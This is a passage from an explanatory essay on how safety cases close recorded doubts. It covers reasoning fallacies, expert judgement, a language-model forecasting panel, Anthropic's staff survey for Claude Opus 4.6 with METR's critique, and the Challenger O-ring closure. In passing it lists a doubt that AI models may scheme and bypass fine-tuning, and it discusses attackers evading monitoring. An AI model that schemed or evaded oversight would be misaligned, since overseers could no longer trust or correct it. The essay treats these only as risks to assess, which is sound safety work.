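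Bloomfield and Rushby give an example from software testing. A test oracle is whatever decides whether a test's outcome is correct. A developer claims that the oracle is sound because it was extensively validated against the previous version of the system. The requirements have since changed a little, so this validation, though it seems like fairly strong evidence, is no evidence of how the oracle handles the changed requirements. Unless the developer knows more about the oracle and the requirements, Bloomfield and Rushby put the Kemeny–Oppenheim measure at zero.

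That may be too strict for the unchanged requirements, since the old results could still be relevant to them. It is right for the changed requirements, which are the ones a critic would ask about.

A rebuttal can also answer a doubt that nobody raised. "We can take the system offline within ten minutes" would support the claim about shutdown, but it is irrelevant to D1, because a developer can't respond to an attack it hasn't noticed.

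### How often real safety cases contain such reasoning

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for bad reasoning in real safety cases. They found eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that people without specialist knowledge could follow. Two were preliminary cases about European airspace, one for a plan to let aircraft fly with less vertical distance between them and the other for managing the airspace as a whole. The third was for a proposed radioactive waste store in the Opalinus Clay, a rock formation in Switzerland.

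Two of the researchers read each case separately, noted every fallacy they saw, and then agreed on a combined list.

| Safety case | Part they read | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Agreed total | Most common fallacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reduced vertical separation | 9 pages of diagrams | 15 | 18 | 29 | Using the wrong reasons (16) |
| Opalinus Clay | 22 pages of text | 3 | 0 | 2 | Omission of key evidence (2) |
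| Whole airspace | 2 pages of diagrams | 10 | 8 | 14 | Fallacious use of language (6) |

"Using the wrong reasons" means giving evidence that doesn't support the claim directly above it. The vertical separation case included the claim that there was enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Three of the four premises beneath it stated only that somebody had specified various parts of the training. A badly designed course can be fully specified, so these premises have the same fault as citing the monitoring plan.

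Even the Opalinus Clay case, which both reviewers found the most convincing, claimed to take a "pessimistic or conservative approach" to uncertainties without giving evidence that the approach was conservative.

The reviewers often disagreed about what was fallacious. By the paper's counts, they independently flagged the same passage in only 8 of the 45 agreed cases. This was partly because reviewer A noticed that the vertical separation case kept repeating one bad inference, flagged it a few times and then ignored it, while reviewer B flagged every instance. Similarly, if a developer pastes the same stock answer under 20 defeaters, a reviewer could easily object to the first few and skim the rest.

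Three cases chosen for readability can't show how common fallacies are in general. Greenwell and colleagues read ordinary supporting arguments, so their counts also don't measure how often teams close recorded doubts badly. The study does show that both published airspace cases contained premises with no bearing on their claims. Finding such premises takes skilled people. In *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016) note that reviewers check safety arguments by hand and that the expertise is expensive.

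Greenwell and colleagues then compiled 33 fallacies in eight categories, drawing on five general lists from philosophy. Several apply to rebuttals. A restated claim is a circular argument. An unexplained assumption belongs under "unsupported assertions", and a citation of the monitoring plan is an irrelevant premise unless somebody explains its relevance. The results for known attacks are an unrepresentative sample if the developer uses them to support a claim about novel attacks.

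Another entry, "arguing from ignorance", means treating a lack of evidence against a claim as evidence for it. A developer would commit this fallacy by closing D1 because it has never found an attack that went unnoticed for weeks. An attack that is still unnoticed wouldn't be in its records. Greenwell and colleagues make an exception for a sufficiently exhaustive search that found nothing, so a thorough search of old logs by outside investigators could be a respectable answer. A similar distinction came up in their own review of the Opalinus Clay case, where reviewer A flagged a passage as arguing from ignorance and both reviewers later agreed that the reasoning was sound.

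The list is weakest on rebuttals that answer a different doubt from the one recorded. Greenwell and colleagues left out the straw man, which means attacking a distorted version of an opponent's position, because they assumed that safety arguments contain no wilful deception. They also left out "refuting the example", on the ground that refutations seldom appear in safety cases. Both choices were reasonable for the cases they read. But a safety case with recorded defeaters contains many refutations, and a developer can answer the wrong doubt without meaning to deceive, because it is the one she has data for.

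### A drone that loses confidence in its sensors

Gohar and colleagues propose a standard form, the Defeater Card, for documenting a doubt. One of their examples is a doubt about the claim that a small drone's detect-and-avoid system reliably identifies all nearby airborne hazards. The drone flies beyond its operator's line of sight.

The system combines radio position broadcasts from other aircraft with data from radar and optical sensors. The doubt is that these sources may disagree, for instance when something partly blocks the view or the radar picks up clutter. The system's confidence then drops, and it alternates between "avoid" and "ignore", so it may miss an obstacle or react to one that isn't there. According to the card, this happened in 15 of 100 test missions.

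The listed mitigation is to limit the angles of the gimbal, the movable mount that holds the camera, so that the camera doesn't point too close to the sun. This should help somewhat, because glare near the horizon is one of the conditions that can trigger the problem. The card's status is "Open", so Gohar and colleagues don't claim to have resolved the doubt.

If a developer changed the status to "refuted" because of the camera limits, that would answer only the doubt that the sun may blind the camera. The broader recorded doubt is that the sensors may disagree for several reasons and that the system handles disagreement badly. The listed triggers also include partial cloud cover and radar clutter, which doesn't depend on where the camera points. The limits also wouldn't fix the fusion itself. According to the card's rationale, badly calibrated sensors can make fusion amplify their shared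 errors, so that the confidence score no longer reliably indicates whether the system has detected something.

Part of this mistake appears in Greenwell and colleagues' list as "fallacious composition", which means inferring that a system works from facts about its parts without considering how the parts interact. They found it in the whole-airspace case, which supported its safety claim region by region but left out what happens when one controller hands an aircraft over to another. Protecting the drone's camera better improves one part, but the doubt is about how the parts work together.

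The evidence on the card has the same limitation. According to the card, results stayed within 95% confidence bands over 50 repeated flights in changing light, and agreement with human labelling of true conflicts was strong (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). Changing light is a sensible way to test the camera's limits. But to test the recorded doubt, the developer would have to provoke disagreement between the sensors, for example with radar clutter, and count how often the system wavered.

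Fifty flights could be enough for a useful count, but the card doesn't include one. If the old rate of 15% still applied, seven or eight of the flights should show the problem, and the chance of seeing none would be about 0.03%. This assumes the new flights are independent and as difficult as the old missions.

The card does list the mitigation's limitations: the camera limits aren't available on all airframes, some risk of missing another aircraft remains, and the last entry reads "Multiple sensor degradation still a risk." Anyone who reads the whole card can see that the mitigation doesn't cover the doubt. A developer who wanted credit for the camera limits could record glare as a separate, narrower defeater, close it if the evidence was good enough, and leave the doubt about fusion open.

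In Gohar and colleagues' other worked example, marked "Mitigated", the answer fits the doubt more closely. The output timing of a DNA circuit drifted when the delay between inputs exceeded 20 minutes. The mitigation adjusted the chemical concentrations and the length of the short binding sites where strands attach. In a new test with delays of 10 to 30 minutes, the timing stayed within 5% of predictions. This test measured the quantity in doubt under the conditions that had caused the drift. A reviewer should still ask about the binding sites, because the adjusted range of five to seven nucleotides (the units of DNA) includes the lengths of six to seven at which the drift had consistently appeared.

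### Where an argument may stop

A developer might object that some premises have to be asserted, because if every answer needed a reason, and every reason needed another, nobody would ever finish a safety case.

Closing a doubt by assertion is an old problem in philosophy. The encyclopedia entry *Pyrrhonian Problematic, The* describes how ancient sceptics used three patterns of argument associated with Agrippa: someone who has to defend a belief can go on giving reasons forever, argue in a circle, or stop at an unsupported assertion. If he refuses to give a reason for that assertion, the sceptic concludes that the only justified attitude is to suspend judgement. According to the entry *Agrippa (c. 50 BCE–c. 150 CE)*, Aristotle already knew of such objections and saw that basic propositions had to be more than assumptions. Philosophers still dispute how to achieve this.

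Safety engineers don't need a general solution, because they are answering particular doubts. The test with 40 attacks assumes that the clocks used to time the detections were roughly right. Someone who believes D1 can accept this assumption and still believe D1 until she sees the results, so the engineers can reasonably rely on it without further support. They can't rely on the claim that attackers are no longer able to hide for more than a day, because she disputes that.

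A stopping point can lose this status. If somebody finds that one of the clocks was a day slow, the developer can no longer assume the clocks were right. A critic who only keeps asking "how do you know?" hasn't given a comparable reason for doubt. Bloomfield and colleagues allow a team to look into a vague doubt and dismiss it as unwarranted. D1 can't be dismissed this way, because it cites actual attacks that went unnoticed.

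The Opalinus Clay case is a harder example. Its argument covers at least the next ten million years, and it assumes that any future human actions affecting the store will use present-day technology or moderate developments of it. Greenwell and colleagues find it hard to see how one could avoid this assumption, but point out that unforeseen inventions could make the analysis irrelevant. The assumption seems acceptable as a stated limit on the analysis, since nobody can collect evidence about technology in the distant future. But it would be a poor answer to a defeater about future drilling technology, because it would rule out the critic's concern by assumption. The operator would do better to say that the risk remains and explain why it is tolerable.

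An assumption that closes a doubt needs a better justification than one that keeps it open, because a mistake there can do more harm. In the example of the light, Bloomfield and colleagues say that in normal practice they would uphold the doubt about future failure with a bare assumption that the light could fail in the near future, and then revise the case. If that assumption is wrong, the team has done some unnecessary work. But if a developer wrongly assumes that attackers can't hide, people may rely on a system that is under attack.

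A developer who has no answer yet can still write down what she hopes to show. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest marking gaps in an unfinished argument with an unsupported "something missing here" claim, as a constant reminder that the step is incomplete. The developer could likewise enter "attackers can no longer hide from monitoring for more than a day" as an unsupported claim. This would leave D1 open and show her colleagues what they still have to find out, whereas entering the same sentence as an assumption would close D1.

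## Closing a doubt by expert judgement

A developer who has no independent reason to offer may turn to an expert. This can help if, for example, a specialist in intrusion detection studies the attacks behind D1 and explains why this monitoring would have caught them within a day, because readers can check her explanation. But if the safety case contains only her name and the word "agreed", readers learn little more than they did from the sentence about the experienced team, though they are more likely to be convinced.

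### Estimates, interpretations and verdicts

An expert can estimate something, interpret evidence, or declare that a doubt is closed. The statements in this table are invented.

| Use of judgement | What the expert says about D1 | What could show that she is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | "I expect this monitoring to miss one novel attack in ten for more than a day." | Later tests and incidents, or her record on similar estimates |
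| Interpretation | "The 40 test attacks were as well hidden as the historical ones." | A comparison of the techniques in both sets of attacks |
| Verdict | "I have reviewed D1 and consider it closed." | Nothing, until she gives her reasons |

An expert's estimate is usually weaker evidence than a measurement, but it predicts how the monitoring will perform, so later events can prove it wrong. It can also go against the developer, as when a specialist expects the monitoring to miss one novel attack in ten and so rejects the one-day claim, which covers every novel attack.

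Interpretation is harder to avoid, because someone has to judge how test results are relevant. Barrett and colleagues imagine monitoring that combines automated analysis of dark web chat groups with threat intelligence shared between companies. The value of adding the second source depends on how often it reveals attacks that the first one misses, and Barrett and colleagues leave that estimate to expert judgement. Other people can still check the estimate by comparing the attacks each source found. Suppose each source picked up 12 of the last 20 novel attacks. If both found the same 12, the second source added no coverage, but if they had only six in common, together they found 18.

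A verdict describes the status of D1 but adds no information about the monitoring. Somebody has to reach one, because changing a defeater's status is a decision. But the decision needs a reason, and a bare verdict records only that somebody decided. If a second specialist declares D1 open, the only way to settle the disagreement is to examine both specialists' reasons. Bloomfield and colleagues, who leave the soundness of a case to human judgement, admit that such judgement is fallible and call "vigorous and skeptical debate" the best defence. A bare verdict gives the debaters nothing to discuss, so it can't close a doubt on its own, however distinguished the expert.

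British defence engineers use the abbreviation SQEP, for suitably qualified and experienced personnel, to describe people whose judgement counts. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) use it often in the safety case templates they wrote for the UK defence laboratory Dstl, which cover autonomous systems such as surveillance drones. They list defeaters that users of the templates may face, with possible mitigations. One such doubt is that a system's requirements may not capture problems that come up in testing. Their first suggestion is to have SQEP review the requirements. Their second is to review the testing problems against the requirements and justify any differences.

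A team could follow the first suggestion and produce only the minutes of a meeting, which the templates list as a suitable type of evidence. The second suggestion produces written justifications that a critic can dispute. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues also note that anyone who isn't confident in a review panel may not be confident in its list of defeaters. They add that a team shouldn't pursue such doubts so far that the case becomes needlessly complex, which is fair, since somebody could always question the people who chose the panel.

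### Testing an expert's opinion

The philosopher Douglas Walton treated the appeal to expert opinion as a reasonable but fallible kind of argument. An expert's claim about her field gives other people some reason to believe it, until somebody raises a question that the argument can't resolve. He listed six such questions: how good the expert is, whether the matter belongs to her field, what exactly she said, whether she is trustworthy, whether other experts agree, and what evidence she has. In a safety case, any of these questions could become an undercutting defeater against the rebuttal, because it gives a reason why the opinion might not support the conclusion.

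Suppose the developer answers D1 with a statement from the head of its monitoring team, who has responded to cyberattacks for 15 years: "In my professional judgement, we catch new kinds of attack very quickly."

The head of monitoring is competent, but she may not be an expert on this question. People learn to judge well by finding out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do the next day. The head of monitoring finds out how long an attack went unnoticed only if somebody eventually notices it, so her experience overrepresents attacks that were easy to find. A researcher who studies intrusions that lasted for months may know less about running a monitoring team but more about what it would miss.

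The expert's statement is also vaguer than the developer needs. "Very quickly" could mean a day or a week, and "new kinds of attack" might not mean all of them. If the developer enters her statement in the safety case as "expert confirms detection within one day", the one-day figure comes from the developer. It would be better to ask her about the exact claim and quote her answer.

The most serious gap is that the expert gives no reasons. If she gave one, such as that attackers can't tamper with her team's logs, a critic could ask to see how the logs are stored. Without reasons, the critic has to trust her on the point in dispute.

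Agreement from other experts would help if they reached their opinions independently. Five colleagues who have all looked at the same reassuring dashboard add little to what she said. People outside the company may well disagree with her. Barrett and colleagues probably would, since they expect D1 to hold up.

Finally, she has a stake in the answer, because slow monitoring would reflect badly on her. That is a reason to ask somebody else as well, though she may be right and may know more about the monitoring than anyone else.

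Good reasons can make up for most of the other weaknesses in an expert judgement. A critic who can inspect the logs doesn't need to consider who made the judgement or how well known they are. Barrett and colleagues include deference to authority among the biases on their checklist, and ask whether the developer has considered judgements from lesser-known experts. Their example is a developer that loses confidence in a technique for bringing out a model's hidden abilities after reading a well-argued paper with few citations.

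### Measuring how reliable experts are

Walton's questions can expose faults in a single opinion, but they don't measure how often an expert is right, which matters when a safety case includes probabilities. Barrett and colleagues observe that the figures Assurance 2.0 needs to weigh evidence apparently have to come from experts, and that Bloomfield and Rushby describe no process for obtaining them and set no threshold for how strong the evidence must be.

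Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed the classical model, a method for testing experts before relying on them. The organiser first asks each expert calibration questions, whose answers the organiser knows and the expert doesn't. The expert answers each question with a range, typically giving a low value, a middle value and a high value, with a 5% chance in her view that the truth is below the low value and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. The organiser then scores her on calibration (whether the true answers fall inside her ranges as often as they should) and informativeness (how narrow her ranges are). When the organiser combines the panel's answers to the real question, experts with good scores get more weight, and badly calibrated ones may get none.

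For D1, the calibration questions might be about past intrusions at other companies, such as how many days passed before the victim noticed. Suppose a specialist gives ten ranges and is 90% sure of each. About nine should contain the true answer. If only four do, she is almost certainly overconfident, since a well-calibrated expert would do that badly about once in 7,000 attempts. If seven do, the result is less clear, because a well-calibrated expert would get seven or fewer about 7% of the time. Ten questions can expose serious overconfidence but would often miss a milder case.

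The method needs questions with known answers. Here those questions could cover only intrusions that somebody found, and an expert who does well on them may still be wrong about a new kind of attack. Her scores would still give readers a reason besides her job title to believe her estimate.

Verdicts are harder to score because there is rarely an independent way to check whether a rebuttal was good enough. Assessors can be compared with each other, but the two reviewers in Greenwell and colleagues' study seldom flagged the same passages. Two reviewers can't represent all assessors, but if two careful readers can notice such different faults, one reader's failure to find any is weak evidence that a rebuttal is sound.

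### A panel of 50 language models

Barrett and colleagues tried using a language model in place of human experts. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own. Their panel was 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated OpenAI model. They told each instance to answer as a particular kind of expert, such as a technology futurist or a macroeconomist. The panel stopped when the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure was a weighted average that gave most weight to the instances whose estimates varied least between rounds.

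They first tested the panel on 100 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters, even though its training data ended in October 2023 and the humans could follow later news. This is encouraging, but a forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell one question from another. If 40 of the 100 questions resolved as yes, a forecaster who answered "40%" every time would be perfectly calibrated. The panel did give less extreme probabilities than the humans.

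Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel how likely each of eight defeaters was to be sustained. The defeaters came from *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) by Goemans and colleagues, which Barrett's sketch extends. Barrett and colleagues ran the whole procedure ten times, and the table gives the mean and standard deviation over those runs.

| Defeater | Estimated probability that it holds |
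| --- | --- |
| Threat actors' datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% ± 4 |
| Cyber risks may outpace monitoring | 71% ± 6 |
| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | 69% ± 5 |
| Aggregated scores miss real capabilities | 68% ± 5 |
| Developers have incentives not to shut systems down | 67% ± 6 |
| Evaluators may bias tasks under pressure | 66% ± 4 |
| Limited visibility of model enhancements | 62% ± 7 |
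| Models scheme and bypass fine-tuning | 19% ± 5 |

Barrett and colleagues present the small spread between runs as a benefit of the method. It means that anyone who repeats the procedure should get similar numbers, which helps a reviewer reproduce a result, but it isn't evidence that the numbers are right. Every run used the same model, with the same training data and the same gaps. If the true probability that cyber risks outpace monitoring were 30% and the model tended to answer about 71%, the ten runs would still agree to within a few points. Averaging 50 instances reduces the random differences between them but leaves any error they share.

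The procedure also encourages agreement. The instances see each other's answers before revising their own, the process stops once their answers are close together, and an instance that changes its estimate for a good reason loses influence.

Disagreement within the panel may still be informative. On the Metaculus questions, the panel tended to be wrong more often when its instances disagreed more, although the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). A developer could treat wide disagreement as a warning, but agreement is less reassuring because the instances may all be making the same mistake.

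The estimate for scheming gives the doubt nearly a one-in-five chance of being true, which is far from a refutation, though a developer might be tempted to use it as a rebuttal because it is so much lower than the others. The model's own knowledge also excluded anything researchers learned about scheming after October 2023. And the panel can't be scored on any of the eight defeaters, because unlike the Metaculus questions, they have no known answers.

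Barrett and colleagues want these estimates, too, to be used for setting priorities, where a mistake mainly wastes time. They suggest that adding human experts would improve the estimates. Even for setting priorities, the panel doesn't help much with the top seven defeaters, because most of the differences between them are about as small as the variation between runs.

### Anthropic's staff surveys

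Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has surveyed its employees on whether a model can do their jobs. It reported such surveys in its 2025 system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, used such a survey as one of the main grounds for closing a serious doubt.

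The doubt was that Opus 4.6 might have crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, meaning it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Benchmark tasks could no longer easily rule this out, because the model had roughly reached the scores Anthropic had set in advance as the cutoff. The company therefore relied mainly on qualitative impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model could fully automate such a job with current or near-future tools.

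Anthropic acknowledged that confidently ruling out such thresholds was "becoming increasingly difficult". It reported that some respondents thought Opus 4.6 might already be close to this threshold with powerful enough scaffolding (software around a model that helps it carry out tasks). It also disclosed that an experimental scaffold had more than doubled the model's performance on one automated evaluation.

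This process uses judgement in all three ways. Employees gave estimates, and an internal team interpreted them along with the other results. A second internal team then reviewed the assessment, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the company's safety policy gave the verdict.

Anthropic used the same survey in a risk report arguing that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR had seen the survey questions and some other unpublished material.

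Its most important criticism is that the answer choices grouped together very different levels of doubt. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as one who put it at 45%. Anthropic could have reported that none of the 16 employees believed the model could do this even if all of them had thought there was a 45% chance.

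Five of the 16 participants initially chose a higher option. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". More accurately, according to METR, one participant didn't directly answer and the other 15 put the chance below 50% after the follow-up. METR expected Anthropic to correct the risk report on this point.

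Clearing up a misunderstood question is good practice, but Anthropic did this only with the people whose answers implied more risk. If some employees imagined too easy a threshold, others may have imagined one that was too hard, and the follow-up would have missed them. METR rated this a minor issue. It had no reason to think the conversations put strong pressure on anyone, though it had seen only summaries of them.

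METR also thought the wording might have led people to understate what the model could do. One table had questions about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". After running randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity, METR also doubted that people give calibrated answers about AI's effect on their own work. Calibration questions like Cooke's would have been one way to check whether these 16 people could give them.

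The main problem was the survey's answer options, which couldn't show whether employees thought the chance was 1% or 45%. Asking a thousand employees to choose from the same options wouldn't have fixed this. The sample was also small. If 16 randomly chosen employees all reject a view, up to about 17% of the staff could still plausibly hold it, and a larger survey would narrow that range.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own evaluations and on months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 was substantially automating any dangerous field of research. So the conclusion may well have been right even though the survey didn't establish it. But the public use came after the model's release, so it couldn't have justified the decision to release it.

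Anthropic defends using judgement on the grounds that the model had become too capable for the tests. It said it might build longer tasks, but that evaluations might also have to rely more on experts, as they already did for other risks. It had also partly avoided the problem by promising a sabotage risk report for every model more capable than Opus 4.5, written to the standard that applies above the threshold. Compliance with its policy would then not depend on "difficult and subjective assessments" of what a model can do. This is better than a larger survey, because less goes wrong if the employees are mistaken. But the risk report's argument about automated research still depended mainly on their answers.

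Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) begins its summary of the evaluations under the company's safety policy by saying that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. It is easier to judge which of two models is more capable than how dangerous either one is, but any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 could carry over to Opus 5.

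### When there is nothing better than judgement

Some claims in a safety case follow directly from a test result, such as the claim that a model scored no higher than a given baseline. Barrett and colleagues contrast this with the claim that the developer will take its system offline within a day if the safety case fails. Judging the second claim requires a forecast of whether executives would follow the emergency protocol when doing so was expensive. A drill can show that the shutdown procedure works, but it can't show whether executives would make that decision in a real emergency, because they know it is a drill.

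New kinds of system raise many questions like this, because there is no long record of similar systems. A developer that refused to use judgement would have to leave these questions out or never finish the case. An expert's considered estimate is better than doing either, and the critics of Anthropic's survey don't suggest otherwise. METR recommends improving such surveys and adding other evidence, such as trends in algorithmic efficiency and in spending on AI research.

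The developer should first explain why it can't measure the thing in question. For D1 this would be hard, since the test with 40 attacks is feasible. Having too little time to test before release is different from having no possible test, and an executive may want to fix a lack of time by moving the release date.

The experts then need a question that lets them express serious concern or strong confidence. METR proposes adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people enter any percentage. It also asks for neutral wording and a description of how much access each participant had to the model, because someone who has used it for an afternoon may not know what it can do with better tools. If the developer checks whether participants understood the question, it should check with all of them and keep their first answers alongside any revised ones.

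The developer also has to limit its conclusion to what the answers support. Suppose 16 well-informed employees put the chance that a model has crossed the threshold at between 5% and 20%. Their estimates are a good reason to believe that it probably hasn't, but the developer can't mark the doubt as refuted when its own experts say the model might have crossed the threshold. It can look for better evidence, or add safeguards that would be adequate if the model has crossed it.

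Opinions about fast-changing systems also go out of date. The key question in Anthropic's survey covered only the next three months, so the answers supporting a decision in February 2026 no longer applied to the model by the end of May. By then, people could have built better scaffolding for it.

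## Closing a doubt by promising later work or accepting the risk

A developer who can't answer D1 today can promise to answer it later, or can accept the risk that a novel attack will go unnoticed for weeks. Either may be sensible, since few developers can settle every doubt before release. But neither adds any information about how well the monitoring works, so D1 remains as worrying as before.

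### What the developer can claim today

A safety case might describe all four responses in this table as "managing" D1, but they justify different claims. The examples are invented.

| Response | What the developer writes in March | What it can honestly claim in March |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planned evidence | "Outside specialists will launch 40 unannounced attacks in June." | It has a plan, and D1 is still open |
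| Restriction until the evidence arrives | "Until the June test, only 50 vetted customers will have access." | The risk from those 50 customers is acceptable, if it has evidence for that |
| Monitoring in service | "After release, we'll record how long each attack went unnoticed." | It may learn about slow detection after an attack has happened |
| Acceptance as residual risk | "A novel attack may go unnoticed for weeks. We accept this because the system can do little harm in that time." | It knows about the risk and considers it tolerable for the stated reason |

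A planned test provides almost no evidence until its results arrive, for the same reason that an approved monitoring plan provides almost none. A developer that marks D1 as refuted in March is counting a result it may not get.

Restricting access can lower the risk straight away, because 50 vetted customers are less likely to include an attacker than the general public is. The developer can then narrow its top-level claim to those customers, but it still has to show that the restriction works, since an attacker could steal a customer's password.

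Monitoring in service is a weak answer to D1 in particular, because D1 is a doubt about monitoring. The records become useful only once somebody has discovered an attack and worked out when it began.

A developer can refute a doubt, remove it with a change, or accept it, and a promise of later work does none of these. A developer that wants to deploy before June therefore has to restrict the system enough that D1 no longer applies, or accept the risk until June. Deferring the work is at best a temporary acceptance of the risk, and the developer should justify it as one.

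### Leaving the doubt visible until the evidence arrives

Diemert and colleagues designed an argument pattern for safety cases whose evidence arrives in stages. A safety case describes what its authors know on a particular day, such as the day they submit it to a regulator, but test results and field data keep arriving afterwards. The pattern includes the missing evidence from the start:

1. The authors record a defeater.
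2. Beneath it, they list the evidence and claims that would help to answer it, and mark any evidence they don't yet have as "UNA" (unavailable).
3. They write inference rules that state how much confidence each combination of evidence would give them that the doubt is resolved. The scale is unknown, low, moderate or high.
4. When new evidence arrives and proves acceptable, a rule with a higher level of confidence may apply.

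Their simplest example is a doubt that a sorting routine contains a defect. Code inspection records and unit test results are available, but a formal proof is not. One rule gives moderate confidence for the inspection and tests together, because neither can prove that the code has no defects. Another rule raises the confidence once the proof exists. Until then, the rules allow only moderate confidence.

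A longer example comes from Diemert and colleagues' experience with a Canadian air traffic control system. Controllers give each aircraft a code, which the software uses to tell aircraft apart. If two aircraft in the same airspace share a code, the software could display one aircraft's altitude as the other's. One doubt is that an aircraft may arrive with a code that another is already using. The answer is that the system detects duplicates and people resolve them quickly enough. Part of the evidence for detection comes from simulations.

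A further doubt is that the simulations may not cover enough operating conditions. Their scripts come from real operations, but the analysis of whether the scripts cover the known hazardous scenarios is marked "UNA". The rules allow high confidence if this analysis is available and only low confidence if it isn't. The low confidence also applies to the higher-level claim that the system deals with arriving aircraft, so that claim can't be made with high confidence.

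For D1, a developer could write one rule that good results on known attacks give low confidence, and another that a perfect result in the 40-attack test raises this to moderate. Writing these rules in March, before the June test, would make it harder for the developer to decide in July that a perfect result settled everything.

The pattern also lets authors add counter-evidence, such as field reports of the software malfunctioning, with a rule for how it changes their confidence. But it has no place for a deadline, so a piece of evidence could stay marked "UNA" for the life of the system. It also leaves open whether anyone may use the system in the meantime.

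The choice of label also matters. In the air traffic example, Diemert and colleagues call a doubt about whether the simulation models match the real system "undeveloped" in one place and "residual" in another. The difference doesn't affect their illustration, but it would matter in a real case, because "undeveloped" means that nobody has argued about the doubt yet, while "residual" means that somebody has decided to accept it.

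### Challenger and the plan to fix the seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the accident to a failed joint in one of the two solid rocket boosters. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary, sealed each joint against hot gas. Morton Thiokol built the booster motors for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center.

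Gas had damaged O-rings on many earlier flights. The commission's report and hearings show how NASA and Thiokol handled the problem.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 5 April 1984 | NASA headquarters orders a formal review of how the joints are sealed, due by 30 May |
| 4 May 1984 | Thiokol replies with a plan of work |
| 25 June 1985 | Thiokol finds that the primary O-ring in a nozzle joint never sealed on an April flight, and that gas eroded the secondary one |
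| 10 July 1985 | Marshall's tracking system records a "launch constraint" because of this finding |
| 19 August 1985 | Thiokol and Marshall give headquarters the final response to the 1984 order |
| 10 December 1985 | Thiokol asks NASA to close all the O-ring erosion problems |
| 18 December 1985 | An entry in the tracking system reads "contractor closure received" |
| 23 January 1986 | Another entry reads "problem is considered closed" |
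| 28 January 1986 | Challenger launches |

Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, had drafted the case for closure on 6 December. He gave 17 reasons, including test results, a task force's work so far, and plans for future tests. When his colleague Al McDonald passed the request to NASA, he noted that fully resolving the problem would take some time, and enclosed Thiokol's 30 August plan for improving the seals. The January entry based closure partly on a Thiokol report about improvements to the seals, also dated 30 August, which was apparently the same plan.

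The work was also behind schedule. In October a Thiokol manager had opened a report with "HELP!" and complained that the task force was "constantly being delayed by every possible means". By December the task force had run one hot gas test, and the preliminary results showed that it needed to redesign the test chamber.

Russell testified that engineers normally closed a problem only after putting a correction in place and verifying it. But Marshall wanted to clear problems that had been open for six months or more. When the chairman asked why he would close a problem that his team was still trying to fix, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it."

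Lawrence Mulloy and Lawrence Wear, who managed the booster and its motor at Marshall, testified that they had rejected the request and that the closure entries were mistakes. Mulloy told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) that the staff who ran the tracking system had entered the closure while Thiokol's letter was still under review. Quality staff normally used the system to flag open problems at the review before each flight, but they didn't flag this one before Challenger's last flight because the system listed it as closed.

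The closure probably didn't cause the accident. The launch constraint applied to the nozzle joint, but the joint that failed was a field joint, which connects two of the booster's main segments. NASA staff closed the tracking system's separate report on field joint erosion the same day, but that report had never carried a constraint. Mulloy had also waived the nozzle constraint for each of the six previous flights, so he might well have waived it again. Managers discussed the O-rings the night before the launch, although they gave little attention to how past damage varied with temperature.

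The closure removed a prompt to look at the problem again. The commission criticised the tracking system for letting Challenger fly with no record of a waiver, or even of an explicit constraint.

NASA also had an interim condition for flying with the existing seals. The August briefing recommended continuing to fly if, among other things, every joint passed a leak check at 200 pounds per square inch. This tested the primary O-ring better than a check at 100, when the putty in front of the ring could hide a leak. But the higher pressure also blew holes in the putty, which was meant to keep hot gas away from the rings. The nozzle joint had damage or gas leakage on 12% of flights when the check pressure was 50, 56% when it was 100, and 88% when it was 200. Other things may have changed between those flights, but witnesses from both organisations agreed they had known the holes could contribute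 to erosion. A developer that relies on an interim measure should check that it doesn't make the original problem worse.

### How civil aviation carries problems forward

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers seek approval for aircraft electronics with known problems outstanding, as long as the problems stay on the record. The FAA's *Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2022) distinguishes four states:

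- **Recorded:** somebody has documented the problem.
- **Classified:** somebody has put it into a category according to its possible effects.
- **Resolved:** somebody has corrected or fully mitigated the problem and verified this.
- **Closed:** a formal review has also confirmed that the resolution is effective.

A problem report that isn't closed when the FAA grants approval counts as open, even if the manufacturer has already fixed the problem. If the manufacturer only plans to fix the problem, the report doesn't even count as "resolved".

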